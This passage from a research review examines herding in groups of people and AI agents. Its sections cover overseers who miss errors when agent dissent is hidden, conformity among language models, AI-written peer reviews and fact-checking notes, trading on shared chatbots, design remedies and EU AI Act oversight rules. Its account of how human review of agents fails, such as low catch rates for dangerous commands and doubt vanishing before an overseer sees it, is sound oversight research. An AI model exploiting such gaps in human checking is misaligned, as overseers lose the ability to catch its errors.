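Researchers also need different evidence to show fatigue than to show loss of skill. A tester who misses a dangerous command after 50 requests may catch it the next morning. To show that oversight itself reduces skill, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, test them without AI, and compare them with similar people who had kept doing the work themselves.

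Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These reasons explain why adapting may be difficult, but they do not show that people will fail to adapt.

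Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and records would help but would not solve the problem, because people rarely study every detail and an explanation can itself anchor them. Chanda and colleagues' results give this view some support, since physicians gave up correct answers most often when the AI's sources seemed convincing.

### A hypothetical count of missed errors

Hiding dissent could lead overseers to miss more errors. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose agents get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and overseers catch 60% of errors when they see that an agent dissented but 30% when they see only a unanimous verdict. If an agent dissented in all 100 wrong cases, overseers would miss 40 errors with the dissent shown and 70 with it hidden.

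If an agent dissented in all 100 of these cases, 40 errors would pass review when the screen showed the dissent and 70 when it did not. This would leave 4% of decisions wrong with the dissent shown and 7% without it.

This counts only missed errors. Dissent could also lead overseers to reject some of the 900 correct recommendations. If a wrongly rejected recommendation is as harmful as a missed error, showing dissent is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than 30 extra rejections, or about 3.3% of the correct recommendations. If a missed error does much more harm, as it often does in medicine, showing dissent would be worthwhile even with more extra rejections than that.

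The catch rates of 60% for overseers who see the dissent and 30% for those who do not are assumptions, which none of the experiments above measured. Tsuchiya and Baba's panels gave somewhat similar numbers, but their participants had already answered each question themselves. Anthropic measured a catch rate of 13.6% for dangerous commands from a single coding agent. At that rate, 86 of the 100 errors would pass. The 10% error rate is also an assumption, and the real figure would depend on the agents and the task.

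### When agents herd before the overseer sees the result

There may be no dissent to show in the final votes, although the example has so far assumed otherwise. The "3 of 3" on the head of department's screen was an accurate count of those votes. The third agent's doubt had disappeared when it switched its vote, before anyone wrote the summary.

In *Who Has The Final Say?* (2025), a GPT model almost always conformed to a unanimous group of eight but resisted a single opponent in roughly 60% of trials. An overseer who sees nine matching votes may therefore be looking at one opinion that spread through the group.

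Suppose that in 60 of the 100 errors in the hypothetical, one of three agents starts with the right answer and the other two are wrong. In the other 40, all three start out wrong. The overseer catches 60% of errors when she sees dissent and 30% when she doesn't. If the lone agent always keeps its answer and she sees it, she catches 48 errors and misses 52. If the lone agent switches to the wrong answer half the time, she sees dissent in only 30 cases, so she catches 39 errors and misses 61.

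| Errors that pass, out of 100 | Screen shows only the majority's verdict | Screen shows any remaining dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Lone agent gives way half the time | 70 | 61 |
| Lone agent always keeps its answer | 70 | 52 |

With these numbers, stopping the herding prevents no errors if the screen still hides dissent, because the overseer sees the same verdict either way. Showing dissent without stopping the herding prevents 9 errors, and doing both prevents 18. Displaying the final votes accurately is therefore only a partial remedy, because it leaves out the agents' first answers.

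The experiments above examine these two stages separately. *Who Has The Final Say?* tested whether a model gives way to others, while Govers and colleagues tested how people respond to a display of agreement among commenters. Tsuchiya and Baba showed people several AI advisers, but those advisers could not influence one another. To test both stages at once, researchers could let agents see each other's answers in some groups but not in others. They would then show overseers either the final verdict alone or the verdict with each agent's first answer, and count the errors that overseers accept and the correct recommendations they reject.

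## Evidence from systems in use

Researchers decide who sees whose answers in laboratory experiments, but they often have only the final choices from systems already in use. Those choices look the same whether people copied each other, used the same model or saw the same facts.

Similarly, observational data on social networks usually can't show how much one friend influenced another. Friends often behave alike, but people also choose friends who resemble them. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early study of a social network for AI agents, cites earlier work on this problem.

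### Data that could separate the causes

Three kinds of data would help. The table gives what a researcher should expect to see under each explanation.

| Data | They copied each other | They used the same model | They saw the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: who could see earlier choices | Agreement grows once people can see earlier choices | People agree without seeing any | People agree without seeing any |
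| Random exposure: some people lose the AI tool by chance | Little change | Agreement falls | Little change |
| A new version of the model | Little change | Its users change their choices together | No change |

Real cases can combine these causes. If a few recruiters follow a screening agent and the rest copy them, an outage of the agent would reduce agreement even among recruiters who never use it.

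### Peer review

Scientific conferences ask several people to review each paper because different readers should notice different problems. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, tested whether reviewers still do, mainly with reviews from ICLR, a large machine learning conference. A language model listed the problems each review raised and matched those that appeared in two reviews of the same paper. Gusev measured overlap as the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises eight problems, another raises five and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

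The average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviewers wrote in autumn 2026. Authors lost less feedback than this increase suggests, since three reviews of a paper together described 19.0 different problems on average, compared with 19.9 a year earlier.

Copying probably explains little of the increase. ICLR released the initial reviews together, and Gusev collected the 2027 reviews eight days later, so reviewers had little time to revise theirs after reading the others.

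There is better evidence for shared AI use. In the 2026 and 2027 conferences combined, when a detector flagged two reviews of a paper as AI-written, they overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Because both pairs concern the same paper, the difference can't be due to some papers having more obvious flaws. Style explains only part of it, since rewriting human reviews with a language model raised their overlap by less than one percentage point. Reviews from before ChatGPT that scored high on the detector showed no similar gap.

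But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. The detector may have missed some AI use, or the newer papers may have had more obvious flaws. The measurement also uses language models to match criticisms, and Gusev checked that step only against other language models.

A randomised trial at another machine learning conference, ICML, found that whether reviewers were allowed to use AI had almost no effect on decisions (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The organisers took papers whose authors allowed limited AI use in reviewing and randomly moved 10% of them to reviewers who had to work without it. The conference accepted 27.0% of the 1,686 papers it moved and 26.5% of the 15,191 others. Average scores were also nearly identical.

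The trial tested a rule, and many reviewers broke it. A detector classed only 59% of the reviews of the moved papers as human-written, compared with 37% for the others. Given its sample sizes, the trial could also have missed a difference of about two percentage points in acceptance rates. Even if the rates were equal, AI use could have changed which papers got in by helping some and hurting others. Kim and colleagues' main outcomes did not include overlap between reviews, so the trial can't show whether AI use caused the increase that Gusev found.

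*The AI Review Lottery* (2024), an earlier observational study, did find an effect on decisions. In pairs of similar ICLR papers where only one had received an AI-assisted review, that paper was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Matching cannot remove every other difference between two papers, so the ICML trial is stronger evidence about policy, but it does not directly measure the effect of a single AI-assisted review.

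A change of model could provide another test. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review ICLR 2027 submissions, separately from the conference's own process. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rated the same 183 papers. The share rated on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with the newer version, and no paper moved up. The two versions still ranked papers similarly on a smaller set of 57, with a correlation of 0.73.

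If many reviewers took their scores from this model, an update would make their scores harsher all at once, even though the papers had not changed. A sudden shift in scores on the date of an update would therefore be good evidence that real reviewers were relying on the same model. Guo's experiment shows how large such a shift could be, but it does not show that one has happened.

Guo also found that models can agree on a doubtful verdict. Four leading models reviewed award-winning papers, and of the twelve that none of them recognised, six received one of the two lowest ratings from every model. An award doesn't prove that a paper is good, but an editor who treated the four ratings as independent would be very confident that these six were weak.

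The evidence suggests that reviews of the same paper have become less independent. It does not show whether conferences now accept better or worse papers.

### Fact-checking notes

On the social platform X, users can propose Community Notes, short texts that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate them, and an algorithm displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, which X labels as AI-written.

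Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, built the largest of these systems and report data on it from June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful enough to display.

On 42% of posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another, but some may never have seen the post. Where the AI and another writer both proposed notes, the AI's was first on 60% of posts, not counting notes that their writers deleted. The number of displayed notes per day was 86% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, but this comparison can't show how many notes people would have written without the AI.

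The display rule offers some protection against herding because agreement within one political camp is not enough for a note to be shown, but less against an error that persuades both camps. The software also deletes notes that it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. As in Music Lab, the first few raters can therefore affect what later raters get to judge.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme, especially on the right.

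Even so, X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this gap. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 versus 0.18).

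Even in that comparison, someone may learn something from one note that changes how she rates the next, and Li and Bakker did not know the order in which people read the notes. Both studies measure success by ratings. They show that AI writers can produce notes that a varied group of people likes, and that X now displays more notes, but not that the notes are more accurate.

### A social platform for agents

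Moltbook, launched in late January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit where agents post and people mostly watch (*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, 2026). Attention there is extremely uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received about 97% of all upvotes. According to *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), a small minority of agents has most of the followers, and agents with more "karma", a measure of how others have received their contributions, tend to have more followers.

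The pattern of upvotes on Moltbook resembles the inequality in Music Lab, but Moltbook has no comparison group in which vote counts are hidden. Agents may upvote a post because others have done so, because the site shows it first, or because they run on similar models and have similar preferences.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. Agents posted more after one of their posts had received many upvotes, and they adopted the customs of the communities they joined. Early hostile posts in a thread were followed by more conflict in the replies. The order of events fits social influence, but a provocative topic could also have caused both the first hostile post and the later ones.

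Some of the behaviour may also come from people, because an agent's owner can tell it what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate this human influence from behaviour that emerges among the agents. Upvotes on Moltbook can't be checked against a right answer, so these data can't show whether the agents' collective judgments were good.

### Investors who use the same tools

Investors do not choose when ChatGPT outages happen, so the outages come close to random changes in access. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days.

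During ChatGPT outages, trading volume among retail investors (private individuals) fell by 5.6%. Stocks also moved together less, with a single common factor explaining 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% at other times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%. The researcher concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, so their individual mistakes no longer cancel out.

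Her results suggest a shared AI signal more than imitation, because the outages changed access to the tool. But she could not see who used ChatGPT, what they asked or what it answered. The fall in volatility is also large for a drop of about 6% in retail trading, so some of the 21 outages may have happened at calmer times.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT made investors' decisions worse. Prices should stay where trades push them if traders act on good information, and move back if traders overreact. The study found signs of such a reversal after retail selling when ChatGPT was available, but most of these estimates were significant only at the 10% level.

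Cheng, Lin and Zhao also studied ChatGPT outages and reached a more favourable conclusion. Like He, they found that during outages trades moved prices less and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. They attribute this to a fall in informed trading, since dealers widen the gap to protect themselves from people who know more than they do. They also found early evidence that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. The two teams disagree about whether ChatGPT had been spreading information or shared mistakes.

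Outages can show only whether traders rely on AI at the moment of trading. *AIDA* (2026) combined a register of 5,868 AI outages with records of automated trading on blockchains. During OpenAI outages, operators on the Base network launched about 24% fewer new trading programs, but programs already in use kept trading as before. If a language model had written the same flaw into many of these programs, they could all make the same mistake while the model was offline, and this would not show up in an outage study.

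Evidence from hedge funds points away from herding. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a working paper by Chen, Sialm and Xu, who identified AI-driven funds from descriptions of their strategies. The average correlation between the returns of two funds with the same broad strategy was 0.021 for AI-driven funds, compared with 0.124 for other funds. AI-driven funds may differ from private investors because the funds build their own models, whereas private investors often ask the same chatbot. AI-driven funds made up only 2.7% of the funds studied in 2023, so the result may not hold if many more funds adopt AI.

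AI's effect on hedge funds' performance is mixed. AI-driven funds earned about 0.5 percentage points more per month than other funds before 2017, but the advantage then faded. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 1.8% to 3.5% more a year than those that did not, after adjusting for risk. Neither result shows that the market as a whole became more accurate or more stable, since one fund can profit at another's expense.

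*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that large US investors' portfolios became more similar after 2016, with average similarity rising from 0.089 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence about AI because investors could have bought more of the same stocks for many other reasons. The later period also ended in 2022, too early for language model chatbots to have contributed much.

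### What financial authorities have observed

Central banks and other financial authorities have mostly issued warnings about AI-driven herding. In a 2025 report, the Bank of England said that AI could cause correlated behaviour (GlobalCapital, *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, warned that reliance on similar models could lead to "herd-like behaviour" (AllMind, *Global financial watchdogs to ramp up monitoring of AI*). Economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, worry about "vibe trading", in which people carry out an AI's investment strategy without checking it properly (Paperjam, *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis*).

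These statements describe what might happen, and do not identify a market event in which similar AI systems made the same trades and caused harm. He lists similar warnings from several authorities and calls the empirical evidence scarce. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026), which covers a later Bank of England report, mentions two AI risks, cyber attacks and high share prices in the AI sector.

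*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), published by the European Central Bank, suggests that AI systems differ in how readily they herd. It reports a simulation of investors who could withdraw their money from a fund. Agents that learned by trial and error tended to withdraw together, because each collapse they experienced made staying invested look less worthwhile. Language model agents were less prone to such runs, much as Hansen and Lee's trading agents herded less than people, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. Because these results come from a simulation, they do not show how AI systems have behaved in a real run.

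## Design measures and how they performed in tests

The designer of a mixed group can try to reduce herding by changing what members see before they answer, how they exchange views, or how their answers become a decision. Researchers have tested most of these measures on people or on agents separately, and some only in simulation, so their effect in mixed groups is often uncertain.

### Before members see each other's views

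The hiring committee could ask everyone to write down a choice before the first vote. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students made far fewer errors after signing a sheet with their own answers. This may work less well when the advice comes from an AI. In the news experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalysed, the majority was right about as often whether people judged a story before or after seeing the AI's prediction.

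Those people had little accuracy to protect, because their own impressions were barely better than chance. But Tsuchiya and Baba also had every participant answer before seeing any advice, and many still gave up correct answers when a unanimous panel contradicted them. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done otherwise.

The committee could also hide the running tally until everyone has voted. In Music Lab, this made results depend less on who chose first, both with people and with agents, but those experiments could not measure accuracy. The 1992 cascade model gives an idea of the possible gain. People who are each right 70% of the time and vote in turn end up right about 75% of the time. If eleven such people voted secretly and independently, their majority would be right about 92% of the time. Eleven copies of one language model would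 gain much less, because they share errors.

A platform might instead hide the AI's prediction at first and show it later. Lu and colleagues simulated this with 50 users. When the AI was more accurate than a single user, every user from the time its prediction appeared followed it. If the prediction appeared only in the second half of the sequence, however, the overall majority still reflected the earlier users' choices. Delay therefore left later users just as dependent on the AI and made the final tally harder to interpret.

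### Different AI signals and expert review

Lu and colleagues had more success, again only in simulation, when they gave each user a separate AI prediction. The simulated users were right 70% of the time on their own. In a crowd where 60% of users gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much, separate predictions raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99% when the AI was right 85% of the time. When the AI was right 60% of the time, the crowd's accuracy rose from 77% to 88%.

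Giving each person a separate AI prediction helped even crowds that trusted the AI too much. These people follow their own AI's prediction instead of the crowd, so every judgment adds new evidence to the record.

The simulation assumed that the separate predictions had independent errors, so these results are a best case. Real models share many errors, as Kohli found, so a platform with several models would gain less. Varying what agents see can still help when they all run on one model, as Ezaki and colleagues found when they warned only a few simulated commuters about congestion.

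The other remedy Lu and colleagues simulated was to call in an expert, assumed to be always right, when a crowd took unusually long to settle on an answer. Crowds settle faster when the AI is right, because people's own impressions then tend to agree with it, but the difference is small. If users are 70% accurate and the AI is less accurate, the first user to copy the crowd is at position 2.6 in the queue on average when the AI is right and 3.2 when it is wrong.

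In crowds that gave the AI little weight, expert review preserved nearly all correct predictions and corrected about 70% of wrong ones. The simple rule of calling the expert whenever the first user contradicts the AI would give the same figures, because the first user contradicts the AI 30% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. With an AI that is 60% accurate, the expert would have to review 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of all stories under this rule, which few platforms could afford.

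Expert review worked worst in crowds whose users trust the AI too much, which are the crowds that most need it. These users copy the AI immediately, so there are no slow decisions to trigger a review. In the mixed crowd with the 85% accurate AI, the expert was brought in for only 13% of sequences, and the crowd corrected 31% of the AI's errors, compared with 19% without the expert.

### Assigned dissenters

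Once discussion starts, a group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the emerging view. A language model can take this role so that no person has to risk their colleagues' goodwill. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 138 groups of three people did a hidden profile task, in which they had to pool their private facts to find the best of three candidates for a faculty post.

In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 read the chat. After each message, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative. If the best option scored above 70 out of 100, the model wrote a message doing that and sent it to the whole group or privately to one member. It was not told which candidate was right.

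Without this help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) reached the right decision. With it, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), both when the messages were public and when they were private. The trial can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because nearly all participants also received summaries.

Some of the improvement may reflect better coordination, because a decision counted as right only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. But groups that received public messages also shared more of the private facts about the right candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7 without the model), which suggests that they had better grounds for their choice. With private messages, the increase to 1.9 was not significant.

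A larger trial found no such improvement. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 281 groups of people chose a city for a sporting event. Each group had either no facilitator, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o. Groups with GPT-4o shared more information, but neither the model nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on the decision. The trials used different tasks, models and instructions, any of which could explain the different results.

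An AI dissenter can also change how it feels to disagree. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups, each with one junior member, set up like the Korean groups whose seniors discounted the AI's messages. When the AI raised its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and satisfaction rose. When it also reworded the junior member's private objections and posted them as its own, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, although the researchers had expected that hiding who objected would protect them.

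A junior member quoted in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said of an AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another member thought it was better to decide without the AI and save the energy if the outcome stayed the same.

All these trials tested human groups with an AI that did not vote. Among agents, a dissenter seems to help only if it is right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, showed models the same wrong answer from several peers. When one peer gave the right answer instead, models followed the majority less often, by 7.5 percentage points on general exam questions and 16 on short factual questions. A devil's advocate who gave a different wrong answer had almost no effect. Asch's students, by contrast, resisted the majority almost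 as well when their partner's answer was even further off than the majority's as when their partner was right. Tsuchiya and Baba's panel results do not establish whether a single AI dissenter reduces people's overreliance.

### Labels and limits on the number of agents

Indirect evidence suggests that labelling the AI members of a mixed committee might make people follow the agents less and make the agents follow one another more. The Korean seniors tended to discount AI messages, which would help when an agent is wrong and hurt when it is right. Soffer and colleagues' models gave in to wrong peers more often when those peers were labelled as AI than when they had no label.

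A cap on the share of agents in a mixed group has been easier to study because researchers have varied that share. Their results don't support a single limit, since the most harmful share was three quarters in the road game but a third in the description game. A cap would also have to limit how often agents post.

### Prompts that make agents resist their peers

Designers can also try to make the agents themselves harder to sway. Hussain and Nielbo tested six ways of doing so on 23 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run. Each model first answered every question alone. The researchers then put its right and wrong answers through separate tests:

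- If the model had been right, four peers all gave the same wrong answer. Resistance is the share of these questions on which the model kept its right answer.
- If the model had been wrong, four peers all gave the right answer. Receptivity is the share of these questions on which the model switched to it.

Without any remedy, models kept 74.9% of their right answers on MMLU, a large set of general exam questions, and accepted 59.6% of the peers' corrections. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without answer options, they kept only 17.8% of their right answers but accepted 94.3% of corrections. Deferring to peers this often is reasonable for a model that can't check its own answer.

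The table shows the change in percentage points on MMLU. Four of the methods come from earlier work, and Hussain and Nielbo devised the last two. Anchored Reconsideration is an instruction to the model to change its answer only for a reason it can name, and "reasoning first" is an instruction to work through the question before answering.

| Method | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
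|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five methods and the original prompt lie close to a downward-sloping line on a graph of resistance against receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo call this line a frontier, because each method increases resistance only by reducing receptivity. The trade-off also held within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two sets of questions, so the pattern in the six averages is less likely to be chance. This is probably because the model has only its own answer and its peers' answers to go on. An instruction can make it favour one over the other but gives it no information about which is right.

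Prompting a model to reflect gains 7.9 points when the model is right and its peers are wrong, but loses 15.3 when the model is wrong and its peers are right, so it helps overall only if the first situation is at least about twice as common as the second. In a group of equally accurate agents, the first is much rarer. If five agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, a given agent is right while the other four are wrong on 0.6% of questions, and wrong while the other four are right on 7.2%. Reflection would make this group less accurate. It makes more sense for an agent whose peers are weak, share the same errors or may be under an attacker's control.

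Reasoning first is the exception in the table, with gains in both resistance and receptivity, although neither gain is significant. The gains came from subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. In those subjects, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that mostly require recall, reasoning changed neither significantly. On hard science questions, which these models usually got wrong, it raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which weakens the finding, but someone who knew nothing of the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

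One study recommends that agents work out an answer before they see their peers' answers. Its test did not quite do this, because the peers' answers were already in the prompt when the model began to reason. The researchers also expect that looking up a source or running a calculation would help more, but they have not tested this. The peers were scripted, and no model had more than 70 billion parameters, so live discussions among larger models could turn out differently.

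Training is another option. Hussain and Nielbo cite work by Wei and colleagues, who used targeted training data to make models less likely to give in to users. Wei and colleagues studied pressure from people rather than from other agents, and they did not measure whether the models also became worse at accepting valid corrections.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

A group can avoid much of the herding by keeping its members apart and combining their answers afterwards. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a simple way to do this. One person and one AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

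In the hiring example, the head of department and an agent would each choose a candidate without seeing the other's choice, so she could not overrely on the agent. A colleague would settle any disagreement.

Let h be the chance that a person is right, and let a be the chance that the AI is right. If their errors are independent, the tree gives the right answer when the first person and the AI are both right, or when only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one.

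Accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

If the AI and each person are each right 70% of the time, the tree is right in 0.49 + 0.147 + 0.147 = 78.4% of cases. The first person and the AI disagree in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases, so the tree needs an average of 1.42 people per case.

If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If the third person votes only when the first two disagree, the accuracy is the same and the vote needs an average of 2.42 people per case. Replacing one of the first two people with an AI that is also right 70% of the time keeps that accuracy and lowers the average to 1.42 people, which is 41% less human effort. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the group is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than both the AI alone and the three-person vote. An AI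 that is right more than about 84.5% of the time does better alone, because the two people overrule it too often.

Correlated errors reduce these gains. In Berger and colleagues' model, the AI and the second person each repeat the first person's answer on some share of cases and decide independently on the rest. If everyone is equally accurate, that share equals Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two members agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The figures below come from their formulas and assume everyone is right 70% of the time.

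| κ between person and AI | κ between people | Tree: accuracy | Tree: people per case | Three-person vote: accuracy | Three-person vote: people per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.4% | 1.42 | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 74.0% | 1.34 | 73.0% | 2.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 73.0% | 1.25 | 73.0% | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 70.3% | 1.08 | 70.3% | 2.08 |

As the correlation rises, the tree misses more errors, though it appears more efficient because it calls on the second person less often. The first person and the AI are both wrong on 9% of cases if their errors are independent and on about 17% if κ is 0.4, and nobody checks those cases. As with AI panels, few disagreements can therefore be a sign of shared errors.

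Berger and colleagues also applied the tree to six existing sets of human and AI judgments, on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and world events. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. In five of the six sets, people agreed with each other more than with the AI, which gave the tree an advantage.

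The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six sets, so the tree is worth using there only if you want a person to approve each decision. Only one set used a language model. The researchers also combined judgments that had already been recorded, so the results can't show how a second person would behave in a live system, where they would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed and might guess which of them had said what.

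### Making overseers think before they accept

Many overseers will still see an AI recommendation before they decide. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two kinds of design that encourage them to consider the evidence themselves. Cognitive forcing interrupts quick acceptance, for example by asking for the user's own answer first. Evaluative AI sets out the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one.

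Tests on people suggest that such designs can work. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) cites a 2021 study showing that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. Both studies looked at individuals with an AI adviser, so it is uncertain whether the designs would work as well when several agents agree.

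Prompts to reflect take up more of an overseer's time the more often the overseer has to decide. If each prompt takes 20 seconds, a head of department approving one appointment will hardly notice it, but someone who approves 300 requests a day from a coding agent would lose 100 minutes and would probably soon click through the prompts without reflecting. It therefore makes sense to save them for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

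Challenging people's views can raise or lower their satisfaction. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* hypothesizes that a moderate challenge improves decisions and satisfaction, while too much overloads people and makes them stop using the system. The hypothesis fits both the junior member who wanted to save energy and the greater satisfaction that Lee and colleagues found with AI counterarguments.

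Rewarding overseers for accuracy may also help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice made people almost stop admitting that they did not know an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. People paid for accuracy asked for advice less often, overrode it more often and gave more right answers, but the payment did not significantly weaken the AI's effect on their willingness to say "I don't know". A head of department with a strong incentive to choose well might therefore check the agents' reasons more carefully but still be reluctant to report that the files do not settle the matter.

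## Laws and supervisory rules that bear on herding

If the hiring committee worked in the European Union, the law would soon require the employer to give the head of department the training and authority to overrule the agents, but it would not require anyone to check whether the agents had copied each other. Lawmakers wrote most of the existing rules with one person and one AI system in mind, so each rule covers at most one part of the problem, such as the overseer's bias, agents that pass as people, manipulation, or many organisations' reliance on one model.

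The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. It places duties on providers, which develop an AI system or supply it under their own name, and on deployers, which use one in their work. An employer that builds its own agent and uses it is both. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the current dates:

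| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools (Articles 14 and 26) | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Articles 14 and 26) | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

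### The overseer's bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also help overseers remember that people may trust the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

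Awareness is a modest goal, since some students in Asch's experiments conformed even though they suspected the majority was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk itself. They also argue that the Act's division of duties does not match the causes of the bias. The provider designs the screen with its preselected "approve" option, but the employer decides how many cases the head of department reviews in a day and whether anyone complains when she holds up an appointment.

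The employer has its own duties as a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the logs record when each agent voted and what it had read, an investigator could check whether the agents had copied each other. But it may take longer than six months to discover a bad appointment, and the logs could be gone by then.

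The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

A hiring system on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Lawyers may disagree about whether a new version of the underlying model is a significant change. A new version can change the results. Guo found that a newer model rated far fewer of the same scientific papers as worth accepting.

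Article 14 contains one rule that requires more than one person to check a system's output. If a system identifies someone remotely, for example by facial recognition, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Separate checks help less if the two people make the same mistakes. Both look at the same suggested match, so their mistakes are likely to be somewhat correlated even if neither knows what the other decided.

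### Undisclosed agents

Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) mention AI agents as an example of such systems. According to Conventus Law, the draft guidelines also said that if a provider can't tell whether an agent will meet people, the agent would have to disclose that it is an AI wherever an encounter with a person was reasonably foreseeable.

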